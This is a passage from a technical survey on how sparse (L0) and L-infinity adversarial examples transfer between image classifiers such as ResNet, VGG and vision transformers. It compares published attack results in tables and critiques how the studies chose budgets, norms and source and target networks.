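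From ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, the original generator has no advantage even in untargeted attacks. Its success rate is 25.90%, compared with 27.18% for SparseFool and 29.12% for GreedyFool. When changes are limited to ten steps per colour value, it falls below all three older attacks. He et al. suggest that the different image sizes used in training may be responsible. That can't be the whole reason, because Ming et al. kept the same two sizes and raised the rate to 41.62% with the same share of changed pixels.

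### How much transfer sparsity costs

He and colleagues also compared their generator with two that change nearly every pixel. All three used Inception-v3 as the source and an L-infinity budget of ten steps, so the comparison isolates the effect of changing fewer pixels.

| Generator | Pixels changed | Inception-v3 (source) | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-domain perturbations | 99.91% | 98.10% | 88.96% | 95.86% | 83.76% |
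| GAP | 98.98% | 91.62% | 82.42% | 86.26% | 72.14% |
| He and colleagues' generator | 39.26% | 99.06% | 86.84% | 90.54% | 76.82% |
| | 27.54% | 97.82% | 70.90% | 75.82% | 54.34% |
| | 14.47% | 87.72% | 45.32% | 50.38% | 28.98% |
| | 7.98% | 71.36% | 32.82% | 36.00% | 20.60% |

Leaving about 60% of the pixels unchanged reduces attack success only slightly. The sparse generator beats GAP on every network and comes within two to seven points of the better dense generator on the targets. He et al. conclude that many of the changes in a dense perturbation are redundant. When fewer than about 40% of the pixels are changed, transfer falls much faster than success on the source. Cutting the share of changed pixels from 39% to 28% lowered success by about one point on the source, Inception-v3, and by 22 points on the target DenseNet-161.

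Even the examples in the sparsest row change about 7,100 pixels. The 411-pixel generator did far better on ResNet-50, at 63.76%, because it could change each colour value by up to 255 steps. Its changes can reach an L2 size of about 8,950, against about 1,970 for the version that changes 14.47% of pixels by at most ten steps. Very large changes can make up for changing few pixels, so neither the pixel count nor the L-infinity budget alone predicts how well a sparse example transfers.

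### Newer generators and strict pixel budgets

Work since 2024 has mostly refined this design. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* compares He and colleagues' generator (TSAA), EGS-TSSA and a 2026 successor, GPG. GPG trains the size output to resemble perturbations made with gradients for each class. The comparison uses ResNet-50 as the source and five convolutional networks and five transformers as targets. The attacks change about 10% of the pixels, roughly 5,000, by at most ten steps each. The success rates count only images that the target classified correctly before the attack.

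The weight of the sparse loss determines how many pixels a generator changes, but the weight needed for a given number of pixels is not known in advance. The same paper therefore proposes density feedback control (DFC), which measures the share of changed pixels after each pass through the training data, then raises the weight if the share is above the target and lowers it if the share is below.

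The last column applies a stricter rule, under which an example that changes more than 10% of its own image counts as a failure.

| Attack from ResNet-50 | Mean over five convolutional targets | Mean over five transformers | Mean over all ten, strict 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 13.67% | 4.58% | – |
| GreedyFool | 15.60% | 5.91% | – |
| PGD0 | 18.78% | 6.85% | 12.82% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected version | 20.27% | 6.93% | 13.60% |
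| TSAA | 25.23% | 7.48% | 6.41% |
| EGS-TSSA | 29.24% | 8.87% | 9.48% |
| GPG | 32.99% | 9.08% | 7.95% |
| TSAA with DFC | 40.83% | 12.65% | 15.72% |
| GPG with DFC | 42.09% | 13.45% | 13.74% |
| EGS-TSSA with DFC | 29.54% | 8.47% | 8.96% |

Under the strict limit, the three original generators fall behind the gradient attacks. They meet the pixel limit only on average across images, and more than 60% of the examples from TSAA and GPG exceed it. Their perturbations aren't necessarily weak. About 37% of TSAA's examples stay within the limit, so its overall success rate of 6.41% corresponds to about 17% on those images, close to its average without the limit. But the original comparison let the generators change more pixels in some images than in others, which PGD0 could not do.

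Transfer from a trained generator also varies between studies. He et al. report that TSAA's examples from ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-161 51.18% of the time at about this density. The rate was 28.71% in the newer paper, where the generator was retrained with a different schedule. PGD0's rates in the two papers agree within three percentage points on every shared target. Most of the generator results come from single training runs, so a difference of a few points between generators is weak evidence that one transfers better.

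Transformers resist sparse L0 examples in all the comparisons. Ming and colleagues found the same when colour values could change by any amount. With Inception-v3 as the source, TSAA's success rate averaged 65% on three convolutional networks and 16% on four transformers.

### Do the pixel positions carry over?

Kotyan and Vargas suspect that L0 examples transfer less because the best pixel positions differ from network to network. The density feedback paper reports a relevant experiment. As the GPG generator trains, it keeps dropping some positions from its perturbation and adding others. When the researchers restored the positions it had just dropped, which made up 4% to 7% of the image, the average transfer rate rose by 6 to 9 percentage points. Adding the same number of random positions instead raised it by only 1 to 2 points.

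The positions that the generator found on ResNet-50 were therefore much more useful than random ones against ten other networks. This is evidence that useful positions are not purely network-specific, at least when an attack makes thousands of small changes. However, the dropped positions had recently been part of the perturbation, so the generator had probably learned better colour changes for them than for the random ones, which may explain some of the difference.

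Ming and colleagues divide the image into small squares, 8 by 8 pixels for ResNet-50, and rank them by how much they contribute to the source network's classification. The generator may change only the top 60%. They reason that different networks rely on the same parts of an object, so changes there should transfer better. With unlimited colour changes, the average over the convolutional targets rose from 65.31% to 67.20% with Inception-v3 as the source and from 57.35% to 62.05% with ResNet-50.

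The gains are modest, and two results count against the explanation. Before the restriction, the ResNet-50 generator had put most of its changes in the less important regions, yet its examples still transferred more than half the time. Once DFC controls the number of pixels, the restriction lowers average transfer to convolutional targets from 40.83% (TSAA with DFC) to 29.54% (EGS-TSSA with DFC). The density feedback paper finds that, under a strict pixel limit, the restriction had helped mainly by bringing more examples within the budget.

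### Examples found by queries

The attacks that produced these sparse examples all use the source network's gradients, either directly or to train a generator. Examples found by queries could transfer less, because a query search keeps any pixel change that lowers the source's score, even if the source isn't especially sensitive to that pixel.

There are few measurements of how well sparse L0 examples transfer between networks. The headline results for the two main query attacks are success rates on the network being queried. Su and colleagues could move 16.04% of ImageNet images to at least one target class by changing one pixel, and Croce and colleagues measured how often and how quickly Sparse-RS fools the network it queries.

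*Sparse-PGD* includes a small transfer test with Sparse-RS. The test perturbs 20 pixels of each CIFAR-10 image, about 2%, and uses two ordinary networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18. The other two rows in its results table are versions of the paper's own gradient attack.

| Attack | VGG11 to VGG11 | VGG11 to ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 to ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 to VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS (queries) | 53.9% | 28.4% | 33.0% | 37.4% |
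| Sparse-PGD, projected | 58.0% | 43.9% | 50.8% | 48.0% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 64.9% | 40.0% | 52.7% | 56.7% |

The examples made with queries transfer less in both directions, by 11 to 19 points, but the same-network columns make this hard to interpret. They list a 33.0% success rate for Sparse-RS on ResNet-18. Elsewhere in the paper, the same attack with the same 20 pixels reduces ResNet-18's accuracy to zero, so the rate should be close to 100%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the attacks ran for fewer steps in the transfer test, or "ResNet-18 to ResNet-18" means two separately trained copies.

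The conclusion depends on what the columns show. If they show direct success after a short run, Sparse-RS was the weaker attack on ResNet-18, which is enough to explain its lower transfer from that network. On VGG11, it was nearly as strong as the projected version but transferred 15 points less, which would suggest a real difference in transferability. If the columns show separate copies, all four are transfer rates, and Sparse-RS has the lower rate in each.

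The settings may also have favoured the gradient attack. The transfer test used step sizes of 0.75, while the paper's usual setting is 0.25 times the allowed range. Sparse-PGD stops as soon as it succeeds, so a larger last step can leave the example further past the decision boundary, where it should transfer better.

Elsewhere, the paper's success rate counts every image the network misclassifies, including those it gets wrong without an attack. ResNet-18 misclassifies 6.1% of unaltered images. If the transfer table uses the same definition, Sparse-RS examples from VGG11 fooled ResNet-18 on about 24% of the images it would otherwise have classified correctly. The test has no random control, so some of that 24% may come from a general sensitivity to 20 pixels in extreme colours. It also has no L-infinity attack on the same two networks, so it can't show whether L0 examples transfer less than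 L-infinity ones.

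## Transfer of L-infinity examples, and comparisons across norms

Researchers have measured L-infinity transfer far more often than L0 transfer, though mostly with gradient attacks. Lapid and colleagues provide the clearest figures for L-infinity examples found by queries. They ran QuEry Attack, an evolutionary method related to Square Attack, against three ImageNet networks.

The attack starts with 70 copies of the image, each covered in random stripes like Square Attack's. If one of the copies fools the source network, the attack stops. Otherwise it creates a new generation. It picks two parents, each the best of 25 randomly drawn candidates, swaps a stretch of pixels between them, and shifts a random square in some of the offspring. The attack minimises the margin plus the L2 size of the perturbation. Lapid and colleagues added the L2 term because most examples ended up at the edge of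 the budget and they preferred smaller perturbations.

The transfer tests used 200 images that the source and target networks both classified correctly. The attack fooled every source network on at least 99.5% of its images, so failures on the source hardly affect the transfer rates.

| L-infinity budget | VGG-16-BN to Inception-v3 | Between ResNet-50 and VGG-16-BN | Another pairing of the three networks |
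|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 12.5% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| 12 steps | 30.0% | 61.5% | 33.5% |
| 18 steps | 46.5% | 81.5% | 47.5% |
| 24 steps | 59.0% | 90.0% | 67.0% |

VGG-16-BN is VGG-16 with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. With 200 images, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ±7 points, so the difference between the first and last columns could be due to chance. The rise in the rate as the budget grows is far too large to be chance.

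### How much of this is transfer?

The low query counts of the direct attacks suggest that many of these examples depend little on the source network. At 12 steps, the median was 22 queries on Inception-v3, 13 on ResNet-50 and one on VGG-16-BN, all below the first generation's size of 70. For at least half of the images, the example was therefore the first random stripe pattern that worked, with no search to refine it.

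The same query counts provide a rough control. At 24 steps the median on Inception-v3 was a single query, so the first random pattern fooled that network on at least half of the images. Examples made on VGG-16-BN fooled it on 59%. Most of that 59% could be due to Inception-v3's general weakness to strong stripes, and very little to VGG-16-BN. At 6 steps the medians rose to between 77 and 276 queries, so success depended more on the search, and far fewer examples transferred.

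Lapid and colleagues suggest that transfer between ResNet-50 and VGG-16-BN is high because both use small convolutional filters. If VGG-16-BN was the target, as their wording implies, its fragility is a simpler explanation. At 12 steps, the first stripe pattern fooled it on at least half of the images, which accounts for most of the 61.5%.

### Gradient-made examples at 16 steps

Most work on gradient-made examples now uses ImageNet and a budget of 16 steps. *Season* (2026) is typical. It uses eight target networks and 5,000 images that its source, ResNet-50, classifies correctly. The broadest results come from Wang and colleagues, who ran more than a hundred attacks on the same 1,000 images. The table averages some of their untargeted results from ResNet-50 over three undefended convolutional targets (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four undefended transformers. The rates count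 all 1,000 examples, whether or not they fooled the source.

| Attack | How it chooses the perturbation | Convolutional targets | Transformers | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | One step of full size | 45.2% | 16.0% | 40.0% |
| Iterative version | Ten small steps | 29.3% | 12.3% | 39.7% |
| With momentum | Each step partly continues the earlier ones | 49.6% | 22.8% | 40.6% |
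| With variance tuning | Momentum, corrected by gradients at nearby points | 65.0% | 46.7% | 41.9% |
| MEF | Looks for regions where the loss stays high all around | 93.6% | 81.6% | 47.6% |
| LTP | A trained generator that disrupts the source's internal features | 99.0% | 78.9% | 41.1% |
| OPS | Gradients under many random transformations and perturbations | 98.7% | 94.8% | 60.9% |

Transfer to the convolutional targets ranges from 29% to 99% across attacks, even with the same norm, budget and source. No single figure can therefore represent "L-infinity transfer", and a comparison with L0 depends heavily on which attack is chosen for each norm. The attacks near the bottom of the table use gradients from many neighbouring points or altered copies of the image, or train on many images. All of these methods make it harder to exploit a detail that exists only in one network at one point.

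Other recent attacks reach similar levels. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports an average of 93.58% over its convolutional and transformer targets, with the transformer DeiT-B as the source. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025) attacks four transformers at once and averages about 88.3% on targets of a different type. Both use the 16-step budget.

Targeted L-infinity examples can also transfer, whereas targeted sparse ones rarely do. Given 300 steps, L2T, an attack that learns which image transformations to apply, succeeded on an average of 83% of images on the three convolutional targets and 74% on the four transformers. The targeted results also support the earlier interpretation that the adversarially trained network's 40% error rate is mostly ordinary error. Ordinary mistakes seldom match a preselected label, and every targeted attack except OPS (45.2%) succeeded on that network at most 0.3% of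 the time.

Small differences between papers' results mean little, because test setups vary. Wang and colleagues point out that newer pretrained ResNets are more robust than older ones, and that some researchers test examples with unrounded pixel values, which would change if the examples were saved as ordinary image files.

### Equal L-infinity budgets can hide unequal L2 sizes

In the first two rows of the table, the iterative attack fools ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images and the one-step attack on only 49.2%, yet the one-step examples transfer better. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the iterative attack's ten steps adapt the example to the source network.

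Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021) offer a different explanation in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*. The budget limits only the largest change to any colour value, and attacks under the same budget change the image by very different amounts overall. The one-step attack moves nearly every value by the full 16 steps. An iterative attack moves many values by less, because the gradient is large at a few pixels and small at most others. The root mean square change (the L2 size divided by the square root of the number of values) is about 7 steps for projected gradient descent, about 12 with momentum, and close to 16 for the one-step attack and Square Attack.

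Chen and colleagues tested whether the size of the change drives transfer, using seven optimisation methods, four source networks and nine targets, three of them adversarially trained. They first ran every method until the source's loss reached the same level. Methods that produced larger changes transferred better, with one small exception. When they added a term to the objective that increased the L2 size and stopped at the same loss, transfer rose in every case. Finally, they stopped each attack when its root mean square change reached 15 steps, and almost all the methods then transferred equally well from any given source. They conclude that papers should report the L2 size of L-infinity examples and, ideally, hold it fixed.

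That is good advice, but the last experiment doesn't show that L2 size alone determines transfer. At 15 steps out of a possible 16, nearly every value is at its limit, so two attacks can differ only in which values they raise and which they lower. All seven methods took those directions from the same source's gradients. OPS gets its directions in another way, and its examples fooled the transformers about six times as often as those of the one-step attack, though they cannot be noticeably larger because the one-step examples already fill the budget.

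Perturbation size helps explain why examples made with queries can transfer well. QuEry Attack's stripes use the full budget everywhere. At 12 steps, 61.5% of its examples transferred between ResNet-50 and VGG-16-BN, while 36.5% of the iterative gradient attack's examples transferred from ResNet-50 to ordinary VGG-16 at 16 steps. The comparison is loose because the images and VGG versions differ, but it doesn't suggest that L-infinity examples must be made with gradients to transfer.

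### What counts as an equal budget across norms

Two attacks with the same L-infinity budget can differ in size by a factor of two, and budgets in different norms are even harder to match. Kotyan and Vargas compare their few-pixel and threshold attacks at equal th, but th is the number of pixels changed in the few-pixel attack and the number of intensity steps a pixel may change in the threshold attack. Measuring both on a common scale requires a third norm, and which attack has the larger budget depends on the norm chosen.

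Changing one pixel produces a perturbation with an L2 size of at most 255√3 (about 442) and an L1 size of at most 765. On a CIFAR-10 image, a threshold attack at th = 1 produces a perturbation with an L2 size of at most √3,072 (about 55) and an L1 size of at most 3,072.

| th | Few-pixel, largest L2 | Threshold, largest L2 | Few-pixel, largest L1 | Threshold, largest L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 442 | 55 | 765 | 3,072 |
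| 3 | 765 | 166 | 2,295 | 9,216 |
| 5 | 988 | 277 | 3,825 | 15,360 |
| 10 | 1,397 | 554 | 7,650 | 30,720 |

Measured in L2, the few-pixel attack has the larger budget at every th up to 63. Measured in L1, the threshold attack always has about four times as much. (These are upper limits. Only a pixel that starts at one extreme of the range can move by 255.)

Matching L2 sizes converts an L0 budget of k pixels into an L-infinity budget of ε. In an RGB image with P pixels, changing k pixels by 255 in every channel gives a squared L2 size of 3k × 255². Changing every channel of every pixel by ε, on the same 0–255 scale, gives 3P × ε². The two are equal when k/P = (ε/255)². Matching L1 sizes instead gives k/P = ε/255.

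| L-infinity budget | Equal number of pixels by L2 | Equal number of pixels by L1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 steps on CIFAR-10 | 1 | 32 |
| 16 steps on ImageNet (224 by 224) | 198 | 3,148 |

Someone who wants a fair L0 counterpart to 8 steps on CIFAR-10 could thus defend anything from one pixel to 32.

Neither norm is right in general. To first order, the total movement (L1) would predict the effect if the gradient's entries were all about equal and the signs agreed equally often. But an L0 attack looks for unusually sensitive pixels, so it should have a larger effect per step of movement than an L-infinity attack.

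The choice of norm affects how to read Kotyan and Vargas's finding that few-pixel examples transfer less than threshold examples. The few-pixel examples were larger in L2, which seems to rule out size as the cause, but they were smaller in L1, at least at th = 1. The threshold examples there had a mean L2 size of about 39.2, which is what results if half of the 3,072 values change by one step and the rest stay the same. Their L1 size would then be roughly 1,540 steps. A one-pixel example with the mean L2 size of 183 has an L1 size of at most 317 steps. The threshold examples were therefore almost five times as large in L1, so size remains a possible reason for their better transfer.

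Kotyan and Vargas put the threshold attack's perturbation at about 12% of the one-pixel attack's, but the sizes they measured give over 20%. The L2 limits may also explain this difference, since the threshold attack's limit of 55 is 12.5% of the one-pixel attack's limit of 442.

On ImageNet, the two generators trained against ResNet-50 allow a rough comparison at similar L2 limits. The sparse generator of He and colleagues changed 296 pixels, somewhat more than the 198 that would match the L2 limit of an L-infinity attack at 16 steps. Its examples fooled VGG-16 on 86% of images and Inception-v3 on 26%. LTP's examples, at 16 steps, fooled the same networks on 99.8% and 98.8%. The L-infinity examples transferred better, but their L1 limit was about ten times as large, and the generators also differed in their training objectives and test images.

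### One number for every norm

In *Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models*, Idika and Akturk (2021) compared norms directly by running 40 combinations of attack and norm on 500 CIFAR-10 images, with LeNet, AlexNet and VGG-11 as both sources and targets. The L-infinity versions of the attacks caused the most errors on the targets, whichever network was the source. The three strongest attacks were the L-infinity versions of the fast gradient sign method, its iterative form, and projected gradient descent.

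The budget was 1.0 for every norm, chosen because it let all the attacks produce a good number of examples. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as the description of the preprocessing suggests, this one number means very different things:

- In L1, the whole image can change by a total of 255 steps, a third of what a single pixel can absorb.
- In L2, the attack can move every colour value by about 4.6 steps.
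- In L-infinity, every value can move across its entire range, so there is no limit at all.

The inversion attack turns an image into its negative, which is the same under every norm, so the norm can affect the result only through how much of the change the budget allows. The L-infinity versions of inversion, blurring and adding uniform noise were all among the eleven most successful of the 40 combinations. Ten of those eleven used L-infinity, and the other rotated and shifted the image without any norm. This looks much more like an effect of the budget than of how L-infinity attacks find their examples.

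Idika and Akturk found that many of the L-infinity examples scored low on a standard index of how similar two images look, and they warn that people may see the changes. They recommend judging an attack by both the errors it causes and how closely its images resemble the originals.

The study also does not show how L0 examples transfer. Its description mentions L0 as one of the norms, but none of the 40 listed combinations uses it. The closest attack is salt-and-pepper noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values until the network misclassifies the image, but Idika and Akturk measured it in L2. Ordinary errors probably raise all the counts too, because LeNet misclassifies a third of unaltered test images and the study does not mention removing such images before the attacks.

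### Letting the target choose the budget

Wu, Cinà and colleagues (2025), in *HORNET*, cover L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity in one set of experiments and avoid a common fixed budget by searching for one on each image. HORNET is a wrapper around any fixed-budget gradient attack, and it works as follows:

1. Run the attack on the source with a small budget, 100 for L0 or one step for L-infinity, and submit the result to the target.
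2. If the target still gives the correct label, double the budget and run the attack again.
3. Once an example fools the target, try a budget halfway between the last failure and the success, and keep halving the gap.
4. After at most 20 queries to the target, return the smallest example that fooled it.

HORNET is meant to keep the perturbations of minimum-norm attacks small but make them transfer better. Wu and colleagues first measured how poorly such attacks transfer, using six minimum-norm L-infinity attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. They compared these with two versions of projected gradient descent (PGD). One tries budgets from 0 to 0.3 in steps of 0.02, on a 0 to 1 scale, and keeps the smallest that works on the target. The other uses HORNET.

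| Attack | Source | Certified defence | Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | Gradient-masking activation | Adversarial training with augmented data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six minimum-norm attacks | 100% | 0.4–0.9% | 0.5–5.6% | 5.2–5.4% | 0–0.1% |
| PGD with fixed steps in the budget | 100% | 66.8% | 99.9% | 59.0% | 74.9% |
| PGD with HORNET | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |

The certified network has low accuracy on unperturbed images. Its transfer rates in the minimum-norm results are below 1%, so those results must exclude images it already misclassifies.

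This is the clearest demonstration that an example just past the source's boundary can be almost useless elsewhere. It probably overstates the loss between ordinary networks, though, because all four targets have defences. The minimum-norm examples had median sizes of 0.003 to 0.005, or about one step on the 0 to 255 scale. On the target in the last column, PGD with fixed steps in the budget needed a median of 0.24, or 61 steps. A one-step change would have had little chance there even if it had pointed in the best possible direction. (An appendix gives HORNET's own examples a median of only 0.003 to 0.006 on the same target, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.24 and may be an error.)

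### L0 and L-infinity rates under HORNET

For L0, Wu and colleagues used PGD0, the sparse attack of Croce and Hein. The table compares it with PGD in L-infinity. The "several sources" columns are based on the smallest example that works from attacks on every available source except the target.

| Target | L0, one source | L-infinity, one source | L0, several sources | L-infinity, several sources |
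|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| Certified defence | 95.7% | 93.5% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 99.4% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient-masking activation | 100% | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial training, augmented data | 90.6% | 93.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Randomised smoothing | 74.5% | 69.5% | 93.3% | 99.3% |
| Adversarial purification | 61.0% | 53.5% | 82.3% | 98.6% |
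| **ImageNet, adversarially trained** | | | | |
| ResNet-50 | 67.0% | 100% | 77.6% | 100% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 64.4% | 100% | 77.2% | 100% |
| XCiT-S12 (transformer) | 41.4% | 100% | 48.9% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10 with one source network, the average transfer rate is 86.9% for L0 examples and 84.6% for L-infinity examples. On ImageNet, the L-infinity rate is higher by 33 to 59 percentage points. A second L-infinity attack, APGD, which adjusts its own step size, scored 89.3%, 90.5% and 74.7% on the three ImageNet targets. These figures are identical to its L2 results, so one set may be a copying error.

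These rates don't show that sparse examples transfer as well as dense ones on small images and much worse on large ones, because they are not plain transfer rates. The search uses the target's answers, and an image counts as a success if any of the submitted examples works. An L-infinity attack starts with a budget of one step and doubles it up to 255, which gives nine budgets, and success at any of them counts.

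HORNET's budgets also grow until they no longer restrict the attack. Its maximum for L0 on CIFAR-10 is 3,072, the number of colour values in an image, so its L0 counts values and not pixels. The starting budget of 100 could already cover 100 pixels, about a tenth of the image. For L-infinity, the maximum is the whole range from 0 to 1. At these maxima, either attack may replace the image with any other image.

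This makes the ImageNet gap hard to attribute to the norm. Doubling from 100 reaches all 150,528 colour values on the twelfth query, well within the allowance of 20. If PGD0 still fails on 59% of images against the transformer while the L-infinity attack never fails, a lack of budget can't be the reason. The attacks' internal settings are a more likely explanation. One library's default for PGD is 40 steps of about 0.033 each, enough to move a colour value across its whole range and destroy the picture. PGD0 may never move values that far, even when its budget is large enough.

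Wu and colleagues also report a score called optimality, which takes perturbation size into account. For each attack, they plot the target's remaining accuracy against perturbation size, then combine the best results of all the attacks into one ideal curve. An attack scores 1 if its curve matches the ideal. They compared several attacks in each of the other norms, but PGD0 was the only one for L0, so its curve is the ideal curve by definition. It therefore scores 1.00 on every target, including the transformer that it fools on 41.4% of images.

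These curves could support a better comparison than the final success rates, because a reader can pick a perturbation size and see how many images the attack has succeeded on by that size. The published curves cover L1, L2 and L-infinity on the two hardest CIFAR-10 targets, and none covers L0.

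## How the choice of source and target changes the result

Each transfer rate is measured for one pair of source and target networks. In a source-by-target matrix like Kotyan and Vargas's, a rate can be high because the source produces examples that tend to fool other networks, because the target is easy to fool, or because the two networks have something in common.

### Separating the source, the target and the pair

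This example uses three invented networks: A and B are convolutional networks from the same family, and C is a vision transformer. Every source-target pair uses the same attack, norm and budget. The diagonal cells show transfer from each network to a second copy of the same design, trained from a different random initialization.

| Source | Target A | Target B | Target C | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
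| A | 60% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| B | 50% | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| C | 25% | 45% | 50% | 40% |
| Column mean | 45% | 65% | 40% | 50% |

A row mean measures how good a source is, and a column mean measures how weak a target is. A is 10 points above the overall mean of 50% as a source, and B is 15 points above it as a target. If nothing else mattered, examples would transfer from A to B 50 + 10 + 15 = 75% of the time. The actual rate is 80%, so the other 5 points are specific to this pair. By the same calculation, C's examples should fool C's copy 50 − 10 − 10 = 30% of the time. The actual rate is 50%. This 20-point pair effect is the largest in the table, even though the rate itself equals the overall mean.

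Transfer from A to B is 80%, but transfer from B to A is 50%, even though the pair effect is 5 points in both directions. Of the 30-point gap, 10 points arise because A is the better source and 20 because B is the weaker target. Gradient alignment is the same in both directions, so it can't cause such a gap on its own, but a difference in the size of the two networks' gradients can.

Adversarial examples can also transfer better in one direction between two networks than in the other. If one network relies on both shape and texture and another on texture alone, a change that fools the first probably disturbs the texture and so fools the second too. A change made to fool the second may not fool the first, because the shape may still provide enough evidence for the correct class.

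Real matrices are harder to read. The diagonal usually holds direct success rates, which have to be left out, so each row covers a different set of targets. Percentages also can't exceed 100, so source and target effects shrink near the top of the scale.

### From 18 networks to 69

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), by Su, Zhang and colleagues, reported what was then the largest comparison on ImageNet. (This Su is not the first author of the one-pixel paper.) The study covered 18 networks from seven families, which make 306 ordered pairs, and used L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks but not L0. L-infinity examples made on the two VGG networks transferred well to all the others. Most other networks' examples transferred well only within their own family. Transfer rates were close to 100% between ResNets of different depths, and likewise within the DenseNet and VGG families. VGG-16's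 examples transferred very well to Inception-v2, but not the other way round. The family pattern was so strong that Su, Zhang and colleagues suggested using it to identify the design of a hidden network.

The exact rates are mainly of historical interest. The main L-infinity matrix used a budget of 0.3, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, which is nearly five times the usual 16/255. The networks took images of different sizes, and the researchers added a white border when an example was too small for its target. A 128 by 128 pixel example fills 18% of a 299 by 299 input, and the border itself may cause errors.

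Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022) compared 69 ImageNet networks with accuracies between 79% and 83% in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*. They attacked each network with 8-step projected gradient descent, presumably in L-infinity, using 5,000 images. For each pair, they counted only the images that both networks had classified correctly. Their similarity score is the natural logarithm of the transfer rate in percent, averaged over the two directions, so a score of 4.6 means that every example transfers. Because of the averaging, the score doesn't show whether examples transfer better in one direction than the other.

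| What differs between the networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Random start only | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Optimiser settings | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training method | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

Across all 69 architectures the mean score was 2.73, or about 15%. (The percentages convert mean scores, which makes them somewhat lower than ordinary averages.)

Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than training, but in their results for ResNet-50, changing only the training method, such as the data augmentation or the type of supervision, produces almost two thirds of the drop in score between identical designs and different ones. The 69 architectures also differ in how their makers trained them, so some of the apparent effect of architecture comes from training.

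### Which design features predict transfer

To find out which parts of a design matter, Hwang and colleagues described each network by 13 features and trained a regression model to predict two networks' similarity score from the features on which they differ. They shuffled one feature at a time to see how much the predictions changed. The basic type of network (convolutional, transformer and so on) mattered most. The stem (the first layer that processes the pixels) mattered about as much as the activation function or the type of normalisation. Depthwise convolution, a form of convolution that needs less computation, made little difference.

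When the networks were grouped by similarity, some groups mixed different types of architecture. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, was grouped with transformers such as Swin-T. Both first split the image into patches of 4 by 4 pixels, and they share the same normalisation and activation function. Two networks without attention, ResMLP-S24 and gMLP-S, were grouped with the plain vision transformers, whose stems use 16 by 16 patches. A transformer with 32 by 32 patches was in a mostly convolutional group.

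*Defense That Attacks*, a recent paper, tested L-infinity examples at 16 steps from 8 sources on 16 targets, half of them adversarially trained. It published values for every source-target pair, which makes it possible to separate source, target and pair effects in real networks. The attack adds up gradients at 20 brightness levels between a black image and the photograph. The table covers the undefended networks. The paper gives each target's accuracy before and after the attack, and the ratio of these accuracies can be used to estimate the transfer rate among images that the target originally classified correctly.

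| Source | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-152 | ResNet-RS-152 | EfficientNet-B7 | EfficientNetV2-L | MobileNetV3-L | NASNet-L | ViT-B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 89% | 76% | 62% | 66% | 44% | 75% | 66% | 37% | 64% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 80% | 78% | 71% | 81% | 53% | 93% | 70% | 48% | 72% |
| MobileNetV2 | 64% | 60% | 46% | 51% | 28% | 71% | 49% | 28% | 50% |
| ViT-Tiny | 54% | 52% | 46% | 45% | 30% | 64% | 41% | 60% | 49% |
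| Mean | 72% | 67% | 56% | 61% | 39% | 76% | 57% | 43% | 59% |

Differences between targets account for about half of the variance in this table, differences between sources for a third, and the particular pairing for a sixth. Nearly half of that sixth comes from one cell, ViT-Tiny to ViT-B, which is 26 points higher than its row and column means predict. The next largest positive pair effect is DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201, at 11 points. These shares depend on which networks the researchers chose, but they are a reason to check whether the target is weak before attributing a high rate to similarity between source and target.

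### Convolutional networks and transformers

Early work found that transformers resist transferred examples well, especially those from convolutional sources. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) cites an earlier study with this finding and reports an even wider gap for targeted L-infinity examples at 16 steps. Examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 had an average success rate of 43% across eight convolutional targets, compared with 3.9% on a vision transformer and 0.4% on CLIP, a transformer trained to match images with captions.

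The next experiment used ResNet-50s with slight adversarial training as the source networks. This training used L2 perturbations, although the attack still used L-infinity perturbations.

| L2 budget in the source's training | Eight convolutional targets | Vision transformer | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 43.2% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 72.6% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 57.4% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

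A training budget of 0.1 is tiny. If the pixel scale runs from 0 to 1, it allows every colour value to shift by about a fifteenth of a step. Training the source with this budget still raised transfer to the vision transformer more than eightfold. The low early rates therefore depended considerably on the choice of source and were not a fixed property of transformers.

The data in *Defense That Attacks* show a smaller gap in untargeted L-infinity attacks. The averages below are for undefended targets.

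| Direction | Ordinary sources | Adversarially trained sources |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional to convolutional | 65% | 72% |
| Convolutional to transformer | 37% | 59% |
| Transformer to convolutional | 47% | 56% |
| Transformer to transformer (one pair) | 60% | 53% |

The difference in how easily transformers and convolutional networks are fooled also depends on the attack. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, OPS, a strong attack, fooled transformers almost as often as convolutional networks at the same L-infinity budget.

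### What makes a good source

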